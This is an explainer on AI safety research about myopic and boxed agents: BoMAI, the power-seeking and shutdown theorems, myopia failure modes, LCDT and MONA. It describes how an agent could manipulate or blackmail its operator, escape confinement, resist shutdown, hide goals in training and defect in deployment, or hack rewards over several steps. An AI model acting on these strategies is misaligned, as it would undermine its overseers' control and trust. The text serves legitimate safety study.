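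An agent rewarded for good work does good work only while that is the best way to get the reward. A capable enough agent might do better by overpowering the people who reward it and setting its own reward to the maximum. Hutter's AIXI is an idealized agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes and maximizes its expected reward. Cohen and colleagues argue that AIXI would eventually seize control in this way, and they designed BoMAI, a modified version of AIXI, to avoid this.

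### How the room works

At each step, the agent prints text on a screen, and the human operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode has a fixed number of steps and a time limit. The operator can press a button to leave early, but the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step gets a reward of 0. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it and the door locks again.

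The agent maximizes the total reward of the current episode. It weighs reward equally at every step of the episode, so it can plan from the first step to the last, but it gives no weight to reward in later episodes.

Suppose an episode has 20 steps and the agent expects a reward of 0.8 at each. After 12 steps, it could persuade the operator to leave and carry out a plan that would give it the maximum reward of 1 per step for the next thousand episodes. Each of those episodes would bring 20 instead of 16, for a total gain of 4,000. A far-sighted agent would give up the 6.4 it expects from the last eight steps to get that gain, but BoMAI would have no reason to, because it counts only reward from the current episode.

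The same reasoning applies to every plan that involves the outside world. While the door is closed, the agent cannot affect anything outside. By the time it opens, the operator has already given all the rewards the agent cares about, so the agent would seek power only within the room.

The design needs both the short horizon and the room. An agent with only a short horizon could still do a great deal outside before its episode ended, which was Demski's objection to horizons measured in time. If the agent were confined to the room but had a longer horizon, it could send the operator out with instructions and benefit in the next episode.

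### How it learns, and from whom

BoMAI begins with a collection of world-models, which are programs that predict the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far. Each has a starting probability, which the agent updates as evidence comes in. Before each episode, the agent picks the most probable model and plans using only that model.

Trying things at random could be dangerous, so BoMAI explores by handing over whole episodes to a human mentor, who is a different person from the operator. It does this with probability

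p = min(1, η × expected information gain)

where η is a positive constant. On average, an episode teaches the agent at least p times the expected gain, which is at least p²/η. The agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so there is only a finite amount to learn, and the sum of p² over all episodes has to be finite too.

The mentor's episodes therefore become rare, though they may never stop. If p were 1/i^0.6 in episode i, for example, the sum of its squares would be finite, but the mentor would still take over about 630 of the first million episodes.

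Cohen and colleagues also proved that BoMAI's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds what the mentor would earn. They expect it to do far better than the mentor because it would draw every inference its observations allow, but they call this speculation. Both results assume that the models the agent considers include the true model of the world and the true model of how the mentor chooses actions.

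### An agent that misjudges what its reward depends on

The argument about the door is about how rewards work, but the agent acts on what it believes about them. When the operator types a reward, the computer stores it in memory. A world-model might treat either the number typed or the number stored as the reward. Both models fit the evidence equally well as long as nobody has tampered with the memory.

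An agent that adopted the second model might trick the operator into starting, after leaving the room, a process that changes the stored number. The agent would still care only about the current episode, but its short horizon gives no protection because it believes this episode's reward depends on what happens later.

The remedy is to give such models a low starting probability. Each world-model has ℓ memory cells to use during an episode and unlimited memory to use between episodes. Its starting probability is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1, so models that need more memory during an episode start out less likely.

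If the reward depends only on events in the room, a model can leave the outside world frozen during the episode and update it afterwards. If the reward depends on what the operator will do outside, the model has to compute those actions before it can output the reward, which should take more of the limited memory. Ten extra memory cells would make the model about 1,000 times less likely at β = 0.5, and 10 billion times less likely at β = 0.1.

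Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if its reward does not depend on outside events that the current episode's actions cause. Their safety theorem is that

P(from some episode on, every chosen model is benign) → 1 as β → 0

The argument rests on the "space requirements assumption", which holds that any model that is not benign, but predicts the results of the agent's actual behaviour accurately enough, needs more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model does. It also requires that nobody has tampered with the computer running the algorithm.

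The proof starts from the fact that, after enough episodes, the chosen model accurately predicts the results of the agent's actions. If β is small enough, the chosen model also almost certainly ends up needing no more memory than the true model. By assumption, an accurate model that is not benign would need more memory than the true one, so the chosen model must be benign.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the assumption, and the evidence for it is thin. The researchers compared the size of ten simulated control tasks with the width of the neural networks in programs that succeeded at them. A pendulum described by 3 numbers needed a layer of 8 units, while a two-legged walker described by 24 numbers needed 400. But the same walker on harder ground needed 1,600, still with 24 numbers, so size was not the only factor. The networks were also built to choose actions, which need not involve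 modelling the whole task. The researchers present the data only to suggest that the assumption can be tested. A more direct test would compare one environment with a larger one that contains it, but they found no such data.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, revised the penalty to count a program's internal states as well as its memory cells. A program can store information in either, and doubling the number of states is equivalent to adding one memory cell.

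In his forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen listed the objections that had won prizes from him. The largest prize, $120, went to Wei Dai for an objection about simulated aliens. A short program might describe a whole universe in which intelligent beings evolve. If those beings predicted BoMAI's observations accurately, the program would do well as a world-model, and the beings could later change their predictions to influence what BoMAI does. This possibility arises because the agent considers every computable world. If the space requirements assumption holds, the theorem rules out such models in the long run, but not in the early episodes.

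*Open Problems with Myopia* suggested that planning with only the most probable model might prevent some of BoMAI's confusion about its own situation. A commenter replied that this would not help an agent whose most probable model is that it lives in a simulation.

### The episodes before the guarantee applies

The theorem does not specify how many episodes it takes for the agent's beliefs to become benign, and eventual safety helps people only if no disaster happens first. Lowering β makes an eventual good outcome more likely, but it also lowers the true model's starting probability, which weakens the guarantee on how soon the mentor's help becomes rare.

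Cohen and colleagues answer informally that the agent should learn that opening the door brings no more reward, and that the mentor can demonstrate this deliberately. The agent never observes the outside world directly, so it should learn this about the door long before it can make elaborate plans for the world outside.

This is plausible for an agent that starts with no knowledge. It is much less plausible for one built on a language model, which would enter the room already knowing a great deal about banks, governments and computer networks from its training text. It would therefore learn about the outside world before the room, rather than after.

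### What the operator takes out of the room

The room delays the agent's influence on the outside world but does not prevent it, because the operator eventually leaves and remembers what the agent wrote. BoMAI has no reason either to cause harm outside the room or to avoid it. It earns its reward by convincing the operator, so it could propose a persuasive but faulty drug design that kills people, even though it never planned to harm them.

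Cohen and colleagues do not consider this kind of deception dangerous, because people can keep adjusting the system until it works. If one of its solutions turns out to be wrong, a team can go back in and ask for the best argument against the next one. This works when people discover a mistake before it does much damage, but it offers less protection when the first visible effect is a catastrophe.

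They take blackmail more seriously. The agent could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it high rewards. They reply that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. That is a good answer if the operator is willing to ignore everything the agent wrote, including the useful parts. But the operator might carry out part of a harmful plan without realizing it, and so wouldn't know which action to refuse.

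The agent also has a reason to manipulate the operator inside the room. *Open Problems with Myopia* points out that even a myopic agent gains by tampering with whatever supplies its reward, including the overseer's brain. BoMAI can influence the operator only through words, but the operator has nobody else to talk to until the episode ends.

The 2021 paper proposes two variants meant to produce true answers instead of merely convincing ones. In one, two agents in the room debate a yes-or-no question. One agent is rewarded if the operator decides yes, and the other if the operator decides no. Both lose if the door opens early, so neither can win by causing trouble outside. The hope is that a wrong argument will be hard to defend against an equally clever opponent.

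The other variant scores the agent on how well the operator can predict an event after talking to it. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability the operator gives to the actual outcome. Suppose the operator initially gives a drug a 50% chance of passing its trial, and the agent believes the chance is 90%. The agent then expects a score of −0.69 if the operator stays at 50%, and −0.33 if it moves the operator to 90%. Like the forecasters in the previous section, the agent is meant to predict outcomes as if its actions could not affect them, which would give it no reason to rig the trial. It would still need to be confined to the room, because otherwise it could raise its score by replacing the operator with a better predictor.

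### Building the room and running the agent

The researchers sketched a room that they thought a government or large company could afford. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum and a second concrete box. A Faraday cage, which blocks radio waves, encloses all of this. The computer is built into the inner concrete wall, where the operator can see the screen but cannot reach the machine. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If air leaks into either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the structure and the operator inside it.

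They also consider very unlikely leaks. The operator could in theory send signals by moving around and blocking neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything, but a human body stops only about one every few years. The hardest problem is sound travelling through the glass box's supports, and they propose cancelling it or masking it with noise.

Running the agent is a far bigger obstacle, because it would have to simulate the entire world and a vast number of alternatives. Cohen and colleagues call the agent "wildly intractable" and compare it to minimax, the rule of assuming each side plays its best move, which researchers worked out long before any machine played chess well. They hope designers of practical systems can reuse the room and the episode limit. The proof would not automatically apply to those systems, because they would lack BoMAI's collection of world-models and its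 penalty on memory.

Even a practical version would have a narrow range of uses. An agent that can only exchange text with one person cannot run a laboratory or test its code on a live network. Giving it those abilities would let it affect the outside world before its rewards are final.

### How patience affects power and shutdown

BoMAI removes one reason for seeking power. Other theorists have asked how common such reasons are among agents in general. The best-known results are theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. (Turner is the commenter TurnTrout, who had objected to myopia two years earlier.) The philosopher Thorstad (2026) explains these theorems in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, then criticizes the conclusions people draw from them.

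In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward. Its power in state s is

Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the highest discounted total the agent can get starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over the rewards the states might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves only what the agent can still gain, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

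Turner and colleagues proved that, under most ways of distributing the rewards among the states, a state with more options has at least as much power as one with fewer. Actions that keep more options open are also usually at least as likely to be best. An agent that has shut down can't reach any other state, so shutting down tends to be a poor choice.

The theorems hold for every γ below 1, but "most" here includes ties, and the horizon affects how lopsided the count is. Suppose an agent can shut down for good or enter a hall. From the hall it can move to either of two rooms, and it can stay forever in the hall or in either room. The rewards for being shut down, in the hall, in the first room and in the second room are 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, which gives 24 possible arrangements.

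| γ | Shutdown is better | Equal | Entering the hall is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 0 | 18 |

At γ = 0, the rooms beyond the hall are worth nothing to the agent, and shutdown is the best choice half the time. As γ rises, those rooms become more valuable and shutdown is best less often. But a myopic agent will not necessarily accept shutdown. If it could choose between shutdown and five other places with random rewards, shutdown would be best only one time in six.

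These theorems concern keeping options open. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that, when γ is close to 1, the best policies also tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved that, under conditions that seem harmless, a more patient agent will give up more to prevent or cause the pressing of its shutdown button. As with acquiring power in the first section, the amount it will give up rises with γ. An agent that earns 1 for every step it runs would give up as much as 9 now to avoid being switched off after the present step if γ is 0.9, and 99 if γ is 0.99. This creates a difficulty for designers, because long projects need patient agents.

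The same problem exists on a small scale in BoMAI's room. If the operator leaves after 12 of the 20 steps, the agent loses the 6.4 reward it expected from the remaining eight, so it has a reason to talk the operator out of pressing the button. It can gain only a limited amount this way because the episode ends at step 20.

### Does power-seeking follow by default?

Thorstad does not dispute the theorems, but he argues that they fall well short of showing that AI agents are likely to seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. The claim that agents will avoid shutdown is much weaker, and "power" in the theorems means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, even if the goal is saving whales.

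He also shows that a small change to the design can reverse the result. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never leave. The same theorem now implies that a very patient agent would usually go to Dreamland. In the example above, a Dreamland with 12 states would contain the best of the 15 available places 80% of the time. If a sophisticated agent would treat Dreamland as another form of shutdown, counting states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

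His last objection is that counting possible rewards reveals little about which goals training produces. A person who helps an old lady across the street could in theory have wanted to rob her, but it is not just luck that he didn't. Training, like upbringing, makes some goals far more likely than others.

These are strong objections to predicting an agent's behaviour by counting reward functions, but they do not show that training will produce safe goals. Thorstad supports his more optimistic view partly by asking GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. The model refused, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a system would do during a long task.

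In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the idea that Thorstad criticizes. He replaces discounted rewards with a more general setting, in which the agent makes a series of choices and cares only about the final outcome. He concludes that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that this is often of little help in predicting what an agent will do.

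An agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give it. If one path leads to a choice between outcomes A and B, and another to a choice between C and D, which path is better depends on what the agent wants. But a path that lets the agent choose any outcome is at least as good as every other, whatever the agent's goal. Tarsney therefore finds the idea more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

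That makes BoMAI's approach more attractive than it would seem from the general theorems alone. Tarsney thinks power predicts behaviour best in agents that could take over the world, and the episode limit is meant to make taking over useless to such an agent, whatever reward it pursues.

### Banning agents that plan too far ahead

Cohen later turned from designing agents with limited horizons to the question of how to restrict agents without them. He set out a proposal with Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024).

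Cohen and colleagues argue that capable agents that plan for the long term have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, whether or not reinforcement learning produced them. Regulators usually require a company to test a dangerous product before selling it. But an agent that understands it is being tested can behave well until the test is over, so Cohen and colleagues think tests are unlikely to reveal the danger. They want governments to forbid developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and to strictly control the resources needed to build them. The tools they discuss include mandatory reporting and "production controls", which would apply before an agent exists.

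Thorstad thinks policies based on existential risk need a correspondingly strong argument, and he doubts that the argument from power-seeking is strong enough. But the *Science* proposal depends less on how likely dangerous agents are than on whether anyone could recognize one. Tarsney describes a similar step in the argument for catastrophic risk: if agents tend to seek power by default, developers will struggle to be very confident before release that they have trained that tendency out. He is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves, partly because making agents safe may be easier than many researchers fear.

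No major government has adopted the ban. A later proposal, *Position* (2025), would regulate agents according to the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously, on the grounds that limits on computing power are not enough. Inspectors can observe these sequences, but a long one does not prove that an agent has long-term goals, and a short one can be part of a long plan.

A ban on long-term planning faces a similar difficulty. Regulators could require short training episodes and check that developers use them, but short episodes don't guarantee that the trained agent will plan only for the short term. Regulators would also have to decide how far ahead an agent may plan. BoMAI plans across an entire episode, so its legality might depend on whether its operator stays in the room for an hour or a year.

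## The button test: when an agent that cares only about the present gives up reward

BoMAI counts only the reward of its current episode, so it should never give up reward now for the sake of a later episode. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger describe a simple game in which an agent with the same values might still make that sacrifice.

In each episode, the agent can press a button or leave it alone. Pressing gives +1 in this episode and −10 in the next. Leaving it alone gives nothing. With a discount factor of γ, a press is worth 1 − 10γ, which is positive only if γ is below 0.1. An agent at γ = 0 should press every time. It then gets −9 in every episode after the first, instead of the 0 it would get by never pressing.

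### Why the researchers want the agent to press

An agent that leaves the button alone gives up something now for a later gain. The post compares the game to the marshmallow test, in which a child gets a second marshmallow for not eating the first one straight away, and by that standard pressing looks foolish. But a deceptive model makes the same kind of trade as an agent that doesn't press. An agent that always presses goes after what it wants immediately, while people can still notice the problem and correct it.

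One commenter found it odd that an action in one episode changes the reward in another, since training normally keeps episodes separate. The test links episodes on purpose, because otherwise a patient agent would gain nothing from its patience and would behave just like a myopic one.

Krueger and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma with much the same structure, but their agents could not reason about the game. Xu and evhub ask what an agent would do if it could reason well and wanted exactly the reward that training provides.

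### Predecessors that choose alike

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and what it wants. One version, causal decision theory, tells the agent to compare what each option would cause. By the time the agent faces the button, the previous episode is over, so its predecessor has either pressed or not:

| | Predecessor pressed | Predecessor did not press |
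|---|---|---|
| Press | −9 | 1 |
| Do not press | −10 | 0 |

Pressing is better by 1 in both columns, so a causal agent presses.

But if the predecessor ran the same program and faced the same choice, the two almost certainly choose alike. Either both press and the agent gets −9, or neither presses and it gets 0. An agent that compares only these two outcomes does not press the button. This reasoning is called superrationality. The agent assumes that everyone who reasons as it does will reach the same decision, and picks the decision that is best if they all make it.

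The agent can have reason not to press even if it isn't certain that its predecessor made the same choice. If the chance of a match is r whichever option it picks, its expected reward is 1 − 10r for pressing and −10(1 − r) for not pressing, so not pressing is better when r is above 0.55. The first agent in the series has no predecessor, so it gains nothing by not pressing, but it may not know that it is the first. If it is sure that any predecessor made the same choice, it will press only if it is more than 90% confident that it is the first.

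None of this requires the agent to care about the next episode. It holds back because it takes its own restraint as a sign that it has escaped the −10 in this one. Lowering the discount factor cannot help, because γ is already 0. (The post has "press" in two places, at the end of this argument and in a later passage about goals, where the reasoning requires "not press".)

In real deception, it is less clear how a model would benefit from what its predecessors did. Xu and evhub suggest that the benefit might be existence. Training may alter a model that reveals an unwanted goal, so a model with such a goal exists only because earlier versions hid theirs. Another possible benefit is deployment, which is unlikely for any one version but could be very valuable to it.

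Ordinary reinforcement learning discourages this kind of reasoning. Whatever the predecessor did, the agent scores 1 more by pressing, so training reinforces pressing. A commenter under the post expects standard methods to teach reward-seeking agents to defect in such games, as long as training includes similar ones, though selection among whole agents could teach the opposite. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* makes a related argument about agents that also want reward from later episodes. If training episodes affect one another, such agents accept lower scores in one episode to gain reward in later ones. Training then either changes their motives or leaves agents that avoid acting on them for strategic reasons. The second outcome would again be deception, and it would look the same as the first in the scores.

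### Not knowing which step it is

An agent can know what the world is like without knowing its own place in it, like someone who wakes in a dark room and cannot tell the time. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty, and the post calls it anthropic uncertainty.

Suppose pressing the button gives +1 immediately and takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000. A myopic agent that knows it is at step 5 will press, because only later agents bear the loss. An agent that doesn't know its step might be one of those later agents. If q is the chance that it is past step 1,000, pressing is worth 1 − 10q, so it refuses when q is above 10%. If it thinks it is equally likely to be at any of 1,100 steps, q is about 9% and it presses. With 1,200 steps, q is about 17% and it refuses.

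The post compares this to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance. People who had to choose the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it would have selfish reasons to choose fair ones. The post also describes two myopic players in a prisoner's dilemma that swaps their moves half the time. Each player then expects the average of the two players' payoffs, which is 1 if both cooperate, 0.5 if only one does and −1 if neither does. A selfish player therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other player does.

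A model that cannot tell training from deployment, or that suspects it is in a simulation, is in a similar position. A commenter on a later post pointed out that someone could run 1,000 copies of an agent and reward them for a particular action. If the original agent thinks it is equally likely to be any of the 1,001 versions, it will believe there is a 99.9% chance that it is a copy, and it may take the action to get the present reward. Whoever runs the copies needs no access to the original. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* raises a similar worry about AIs that mainly want to score well or stay in use. Satisfying them often takes few resources, so outsiders might be able to influence them with rewards without breaking into the project that runs them.

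### Paying for the chance to exist

The third argument comes from a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A very reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor gives a person £10,000, provided it predicts that the person would have paid £100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and the predictor asks for the £100.

The coin has already landed, so paying now brings nothing in return. But before the toss, being someone who would pay was worth (£10,000 − £100)/2 = £4,950 on average. Under updateless decision theory, an agent follows the rule it would have chosen before learning how things turned out, so it pays.

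*Open Problems with Myopia* turns this into a game with two buttons. STOP gives the agent 1 point and ends the game. DEFERENCE takes 1 point from the agent and gives 10 to the agent of the previous episode. An agent that simply finds itself in the game does 2 points better by pressing STOP.

However, its predecessor could also have pressed STOP, and then the present agent would never have existed. The predecessor has a reason to keep the game going only if it expects its successor to defer, and it might run a simulation to find out. The present agent could be that simulation, so deferring makes its own existence more likely. If its successor follows the same rule, the present agent also loses 1 and receives 10, for a total of 9 instead of 1.

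A simulation may not be necessary, since the predecessor might predict the choice by reasoning about it. In a real system, a newly deployed model might reason about whether it would exist if it were not the sort of model that serves its earlier versions' goals. Xu and evhub think it might decide to serve them, particularly if it could do so partially and with little sacrifice. The model would then work towards goals from its past, even though it cares only about the present.

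This is the most speculative of the arguments. It applies only to an agent that understands its own origins, thinks its predecessors could predict it, and follows a rule that loses reward in the situation it can see.

### A myopic agent can want anything

So far the agent has wanted reward. But an agent could instead have the goal of not pressing the button, and pursue it in each episode without considering the next. It would be perfectly myopic and still fail the test.

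The same trick works for any behaviour. If a goal gives 1 for whatever action an agent takes in each situation and 0 for all others, the agent maximizes its immediate score at every step. Knowing that an agent is myopic therefore doesn't guarantee that it is safe. The worrying case is a goal such as "do well in training", because a model that pursued it from moment to moment would pass every test without sharing its designers' aims. Xu and evhub think training is unlikely to produce such a goal in practice, because they expect it to be more complicated than most goals designers would train for and see no series of small improvements that would lead to it.

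Training can produce goals other than reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing agent that earned reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. A shorter time horizon would not have made it look for the coin instead.

### Reasoning badly on purpose

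The arguments for leaving the button alone apply only to agents that are clever in particular ways. Xu and evhub therefore suggest a "dumb decision theory". An agent following it would defect against its own copies and cheat on deals with agents it can predict but not contact. It would also never wonder which step it was at, pay a counterfactual mugger, turn itself into a different kind of agent, or build one.

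Causal decision theory meets most of these conditions but fails the last. Before the coin toss, a causal agent can see that becoming an agent that pays would cause it to gain £4,950 on average. If it can rewrite itself, it will do so and remove the limitation.

A commenter said he felt a sense of doom at the idea of controlling AIs by keeping them dumb in some ways while they outgrow people in others. He also said designers would have to give such an agent a quite specific belief about where it and its makers came from, and he didn't think anyone could shape an AI's beliefs that precisely. Xu replied that such an agent might seem dumb only to people, and that from its point of view, agents that pay muggers would be throwing reward away for no reason.

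### An agent that thinks it cannot influence anyone

In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021), Adam Shimi and evhub proposed a more precise limitation, called "lonely" causal decision theory (LCDT). It uses a causal diagram, in which points are decisions or events and arrows show what influences what. An ordinary causal agent follows all the arrows that lead out of its decision, but an LCDT agent first cuts the last arrow on every path from its decision to another agent's decision. It treats its own future decisions as another agent's.

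The agent then chooses as if its actions could not change what anyone else decides. To predict others' decisions, it uses the same guess about its own behaviour whichever option it is considering. It reasons this way only when choosing, so it can still learn how people actually react to it.

In one test problem, an agent answers ten yes-or-no questions and tries to match a particular person's answers. It already knows the person's first nine answers, and matching each one is worth 1 point. Matching the tenth is worth more, say 100 points. The person normally answers the tenth question at random, but copies the agent's answer if the agent got all nine earlier questions wrong.

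An agent that answers honestly expects 9 + 0.5 × 100 = 59 points. Getting the first nine answers wrong on purpose guarantees 100, so an ordinary causal agent does that. The LCDT agent cuts the arrows in its causal model from its first nine answers to the person's tenth. In that model, a wrong answer loses a point and gains nothing, so the agent gets all nine right. It gives up 41 points on average, but its designers want this because the agent has passed up a chance to gain control over someone by first performing badly.

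Another problem deals with deception directly. An agent goes through one training step and then one deployment step, but cannot tell them apart or remember which came first. If it defects in training, it gets 1 and the process ends. If it cooperates, it reaches deployment, where defecting is worth 4 and cooperating 0. An agent that defects with probability d expects

d + 4d(1 − d)

which is highest at d = 5/8. (The post gives one third, which is the answer to an older puzzle with different payoffs.) An agent following the best rule passes training and then defects in 23% of runs. An LCDT agent believes that its choice cannot affect the overseer in training, so it considers only deployment and always defects. That sounds worse, but it defects in training too, where people can see it. evhub described this as the purpose of LCDT. If an agent misbehaves in deployment only when it also misbehaves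 in training, developers can keep correcting it until it behaves well and then trust the result.

### What the limitation costs

An LCDT agent cannot ask a person to open a door, because it believes asking makes no difference. If a person supplies its reward, the agent has no preference among its actions.

An LCDT agent also has to know which parts of its world-model are agents. If the model represents a person as a collection of nerve cells, none of which is an agent, LCDT doesn't stop the agent from manipulating that person. An LCDT agent can also still make long-term plans that involve no one else. It might start building a factory if it expects its future self to continue the work. One commenter therefore thought "myopia" was the wrong word, and Shimi suggested "selective myopia" instead.

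Joe Collman, another commenter, found stranger consequences. If the agent burns a kite that someone is flying, it must assume that the person's next move will be unchanged, so it predicts that they will keep steering a kite that no longer exists. It might also delete itself to free disk space, because it assumes its future self will produce the same output either way. More generally, it would accept any amount of harm that reaches people through their own decisions for a tiny gain elsewhere.

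evhub was willing to accept a world-model that makes no sense at the moment of choice, since the agent's learning is separate. If it deleted itself, it would do so in training, and developers could correct it. This is a fair answer for mistakes that are cheap and easy to see. It does not explain how developers would ever get such an agent to behave well around people, when it is indifferent to most of the ways it affects them.

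Shimi and evhub therefore had a narrower job in mind, imitation. Their main example is HCH, an imaginary process in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of himself. Each copy can consult further copies, so the group can in principle work through very large problems. An LCDT agent could try to give the answer HCH would give. Its score depends only on whether its own output matches, and no other agent stands between the output and the score, so the cuts do no damage. The LCDT agent also sees no benefit in tampering with its internal model of HCH to make it easier to predict, whereas an ordinary causal agent might, for example, make the model always give the same answer.

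Collman replied that a faithful simulation of HCH would contain agents, so the LCDT agent would assume that it could not influence them and would make poor decisions about how to run the simulation. evhub agreed that this was a real concern and suggested that the agent might simulate people by means that involve no agents, but neither of them knew whether that was possible.

### Could a short-sighted imitator be powerful enough?

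A few months later, evhub (2021), in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, proposed a plan built around such agents. Researchers would first find a simple, natural class of agents that can do everything people want from advanced AI but never have a reason to deceive. His best guess was agents that care only about their next action. Researchers would then develop tools to recognize such agents and use them to guide a model into the class early in training, before it can deceive. Later training would have to keep it there. Since the model could not be pretending, ordinary tests would reveal its remaining faults.

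The plan depends on separating what an agent thinks about from what it wants. To predict what HCH would advise about a ten-year project, an imitator has to think ten years ahead, but its only goal is for its present answer to match HCH's. evhub thought such an agent could even make a good chief executive.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, compared finding such a class to belling the cat, the step in the fable that no mouse can carry out. He gave the example of designing molecular machines that have to work for hours or days, which he considered far-sighted work whatever the designer is like inside. Another commenter, TekhneMakre, described this as a kind of conservation law. If an AI's plans reliably bring about chosen effects far in the future, something in the AI must have reasoned about them. Yudkowsky and evhub both agreed, but evhub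 denied that this counted against him, because he had never claimed that a myopic agent would not reason about the future.

A commenter, dxu, asked, "What if any sufficiently powerful objective is non-myopic?" If the imitator copies a far-sighted process closely enough to do the same useful work, it should also copy any deception. If it leaves the deception out, it will probably lose the planning ability too, because deceiving people is one of the strategies a good planner can find.

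evhub's answer was to imitate only processes that would not deceive anyone. Myopia does not make the original any safer. Its job is to stop the copy from adding a motive of its own, such as making its later questions easier to answer. People need a copy because HCH is far too slow to run directly. He conceded that HCH was probably not capable enough, and suggested giving the myopic agent harder tasks. For example, it could search for the hypothesis that best combines HCH's view of what is plausible with the evidence.

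The disagreement then turned to whether training could produce such an agent. Yudkowsky expected imitations of people to be imperfect for many years, and thought imperfect ones would kill everyone if they did enough work. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, asked why a system trained to imitate HCH would not acquire HCH's long-term goals, since it has to plan for the long term anyway. evhub agreed that ordinary imitation training would probably produce the wrong goal, which is why his plan needed tools to check for the right one. He also claimed that researchers already knew how to build myopic optimizers. Ngo asked which ones he meant, but the thread ends without an answer.

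evhub is right that an agent can think far ahead without wanting anything far ahead. A historian can work out a general's plan without caring who wins. But this shows only that such agents are possible. TekhneMakre's objection was that they are unnatural, because a mind full of long-term strategy is only a small change away from using it for its own ends. Nobody in the exchange had an experiment to show how likely training is to make that change. The best available definition of the agent evhub wanted was LCDT, and he did not expect the final version to look much like it, because LCDT first needs a definition of an agent.

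*Recursive forecasting*, a 2026 post by Arun for Redwood Research, describes a more modest way to get long-range work from a short-sighted model. Suppose a model cares only about rewards it will receive within about a month, and developers want it to predict in August who will win a November election. If asked directly, the model may give whatever answer looks impressive now. Instead, developers ask it in August to predict its September forecast, in September to predict its October forecast, and in October to predict the result. They score each answer a month later, against the next forecast or the actual result, so the model does best at each step by giving an honest estimate of the final outcome.

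The method works only if developers still control the rewards when the last answer is scored. If the model expects other AIs to have taken over by then, it may say whatever it thinks they will reward. Arun adds that if the model is uncertain about its own situation, it could do this even on questions that resolve before any takeover. Training should penalize such answers, but perhaps not strongly enough to eliminate them. Forecasts can also cause what they predict, as with the bank run. Arun mentions LCDT as a possible remedy but says it has its own problems.

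## MONA: training one step at a time with an overseer's foresight

Unlike LCDT, which would change how an agent makes decisions, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) changes only what the agent's training rewards. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the method in *MONA*, presented at a machine learning conference in July 2025. The agent learns from one step at a time, and an overseer judges each step with its future consequences in mind.

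The method is aimed at one kind of reward hacking. In a single-step hack, one bad action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user. In a multi-step hack, the reward depends on at least two actions that would not have been enough separately. For example, an agent might weaken a check on its work and then exploit the weakness. (A step ends when the agent gets a reward or a response that it can act on.)

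Developers usually deal with reward hacking by spotting the bad behaviour and changing the reward. That stops working once an agent finds strategies that people don't understand well enough to judge. MONA is meant to work even if the overseer cannot recognize a hack. Its designers reasoned that the first half of a hack usually looks odd or pointless to someone who doesn't know its purpose. If the later reward never counts in its favour, training should not reinforce it.

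### The two objectives

Suppose an agent in state sᵢ is considering action a. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains it to pick the action with the highest value of

r(sᵢ, a) + E[γr(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

The first term is the reward for the present action. The bracket contains the discounted rewards for all later steps of the episode, and E averages over what might happen. Since the action affects those later rewards, training reinforces actions that prepare for them.

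MONA trains the agent to pick the action with the highest value of

rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a)

Here rᴵ is the instantaneous reward, which often measures results and is zero while a task is under way. The approval, rᴬ, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer has to give it without seeing what the action led to. Rewards from later steps don't appear, which is the same as setting γ to 0.

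MONA requires few changes to the usual training method. The researchers let the agent finish whole episodes, split them into single steps, add the overseer's approval to each step's reward, and then run a standard training update.

The MONA paper uses a causal diagram to work out what each agent has an incentive to control. An agent has an incentive to control something when a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward it is trained to maximize. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next state and, through it, every later state in the episode, so the agent has an incentive to control all of those states and their rewards. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the state that its action produces and the two rewards for that step.

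One of those two rewards is the approval, so the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its present action, but not by preparing to mislead the overseer later. The theorem also covers only the incentives that this training creates. A model may have other goals, for example from a "character" that its developers tried to give it, and those goals could lead it to carry out a multi-step hack that MONA never rewarded.

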